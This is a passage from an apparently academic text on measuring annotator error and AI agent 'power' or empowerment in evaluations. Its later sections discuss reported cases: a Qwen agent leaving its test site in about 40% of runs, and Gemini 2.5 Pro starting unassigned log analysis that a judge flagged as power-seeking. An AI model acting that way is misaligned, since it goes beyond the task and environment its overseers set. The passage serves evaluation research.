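| Half firmly favour each page | Same answers | Half mark one page, half the other |
| Everyone finds both answers reasonable | Many answers change | Everyone marks both |
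| Everyone guesses without reading | Many answers change | Marks vary at random |

Only the last row describes annotator error. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without lapses, single choices cannot reveal the shares in $\theta$ unless the options include one for every set of answers a rater might consider reasonable. With two pages, adding the option "both answers are reasonable" is enough. In their simulations, judges selected using one rating per item with this option performed as well as judges selected using three ratings per item without it.

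Raters' explanations can also separate errors from reasonable differences. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences for whether one follows from the other, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The study counts a label as an error if no annotator who chose it still accepts any of their own explanations for it.

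When the annotators checked their own explanations, they rejected about 11% of them. Removing these raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it from 0.35 to 0.69. This larger increase is weaker evidence of better labels, because discarding unpopular answers tends to raise agreement whether or not they are wrong. After the self-check, items still had 1.5 different labels on average, so by this standard much of the disagreement was not error.

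In a study of power, a rater who had overlooked an account's limits could notice the mistake on rereading and reject their own explanation. A rater who had judged permission instead of power would stand by theirs, but the explanation would show which question they had answered. A rater who still believes that the agent controlled the random exits would also stand by their answer. The self-check of Weber-Genzel and colleagues finds errors that people can recognize, so it may miss an illusion that raters share.

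### When a rater's threshold moves

Annotator error can also develop during a study. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied people who solved board-game puzzles with an AI assistant. A panel of three language models labelled the players' messages, for example as thinking aloud or asking for a solution. One of the researchers then labelled 150 messages to check the panel's labels.

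This coder's threshold for "thinking aloud" shifted partway through, after a pause. The coder's agreement with the panel (Cohen's kappa) was 0.40 on the first 65 messages and 0.67 on the other 85. These two numbers alone would fit equally well with the panel having been worse on the early messages. Chance would also produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

The coder therefore labelled the first 65 messages again, in a new order and without seeing the earlier labels. The two sets of labels agreed at a kappa of only 0.40 for thinking aloud, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for every other category. This suggests that the problem was how the coder used that one category, since general carelessness would have lowered agreement on the others too.

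But relabelling only raised the coder's agreement with the panel over all 150 messages from 0.61 to 0.62, so the shift in threshold doesn't explain most of the remaining disagreement. Li and colleagues conclude that the boundary of this category is hard for both people and models to apply consistently. The three models agreed with one another more closely on the category, at 0.75 to 0.81, but they may have shared errors.

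Two raters can also have low agreement just because they use different thresholds. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four coders looked for straw-man arguments in the same 151 passages. One flagged 7 and another flagged 42. Even if all 7 had been among the 42, the kappa between these two coders would have been only 0.22. But the coders also agreed little on which passages to flag, so their thresholds were not the only difference.

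Raters who compare two actions don't need a threshold, although their idea of power may still shift. The straw-man study also describes detecting drift by repeating some items and checking whether ratings depend on when people gave them. One annotator's rate for a related label was about 17% in the first half of the work and 18% in the second. A study of power could likewise repeat 20 pairs at the beginning and end.

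### Three known disagreements

#### Invalid tool calls

In the retail tasks of τ-bench, the smaller Qwen models had higher estimated empowerment than the largest one, partly because their invalid tool calls produced many different error messages. This is probably a proxy failure if the aim is to measure power over the shop. EELMA may have correctly estimated the agents' influence on the text, but the text is a poor proxy for the state of the shop.

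To test this, a researcher could replace every error message in the recorded runs with the same sentence and train EELMA again. Suppose an agent makes half its calls to one working tool, which always gives the same reply, and spreads the other half evenly over eight mistakes. It has 2.5 bits of influence over the next reply if each mistake has its own message, but 1 bit if all eight mistakes share one message. If the smaller models still scored higher, varied error messages would not explain the result.

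Song and colleagues don't report such a test, so it is unclear how much of the reversal the messages explain. The low pass rates also don't show which model had the most power over the shop. Measuring how strongly each agent's calls influenced the database would show this better.

#### Visits to outside websites

One Qwen model had fairly high estimated empowerment on the Reddit tasks but a low reward, because about 40% of its runs left the test site. Song and colleagues say in their results that these visits to other sites artificially inflated the estimate, but in their discussion they describe the same behaviour as genuine control that was irrelevant to the task.

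The high score is a proxy failure if empowerment is supposed to measure skill at the tasks. If it is supposed to measure power, the score may be right, and the conflict with reward is a definition mismatch. Giving all outside pages the same label, "outside", and re-estimating empowerment would show how much of the score came from choosing among those pages. A large drop would count against the score as a measure of influence over the test site, but not as a measure of power in general.

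We don't know what the agent could do on the outside sites. Reading public pages gives it much less power than posting messages or opening accounts would. Researchers could measure this by giving the agent goals that require acting on safe copies of those sites and counting how many it attains. Song and colleagues also call the behaviour "jailbreaking", but the visits alone don't show whether the model meant to escape or just typed a familiar address.

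#### Confusion flagged as power-seeking

Gemini 2.5 Pro received the most flags for power-seeking in SysAdmin, and Azarm and colleagues attribute some of them to hallucination. In one run, the model wrote that it had finished its task and would now analyse log files, which nobody had yet asked it to do.

Human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 flags across all models, which suggests that the language model judge made errors. But some of the disagreement is about what counts as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues say an action can be power-seeking even if the agent believes that it is serving its goal, so starting an unassigned task can count whether or not the model was confused. Yet they also say that Gemini's power-seeking score would have been lower if they had scored hallucination separately, which implies that actions caused by confusion shouldn't count.

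Asking raters separate questions about need, access and intent would resolve part of the conflict. Analysing log files went beyond the assigned task, but it need not count as gaining access, because an administrator can already read them.

An experiment could test whether the model works ahead because it is confused about what it is allowed to do. Half the runs would include a clear instruction to wait for each new task, with the list still visible. If the model stopped working ahead in those runs, that would support the confusion explanation. If it continued just as often, confusion would be a less likely explanation, although the model might also have overlooked the instruction.

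A second language model judge would be a weaker check. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Gemini models, so a judge from another company might well repeat the mistake. Azarm and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected or confirmed flags involved hallucination, so the share of Gemini's score that comes from confusion is still unknown.
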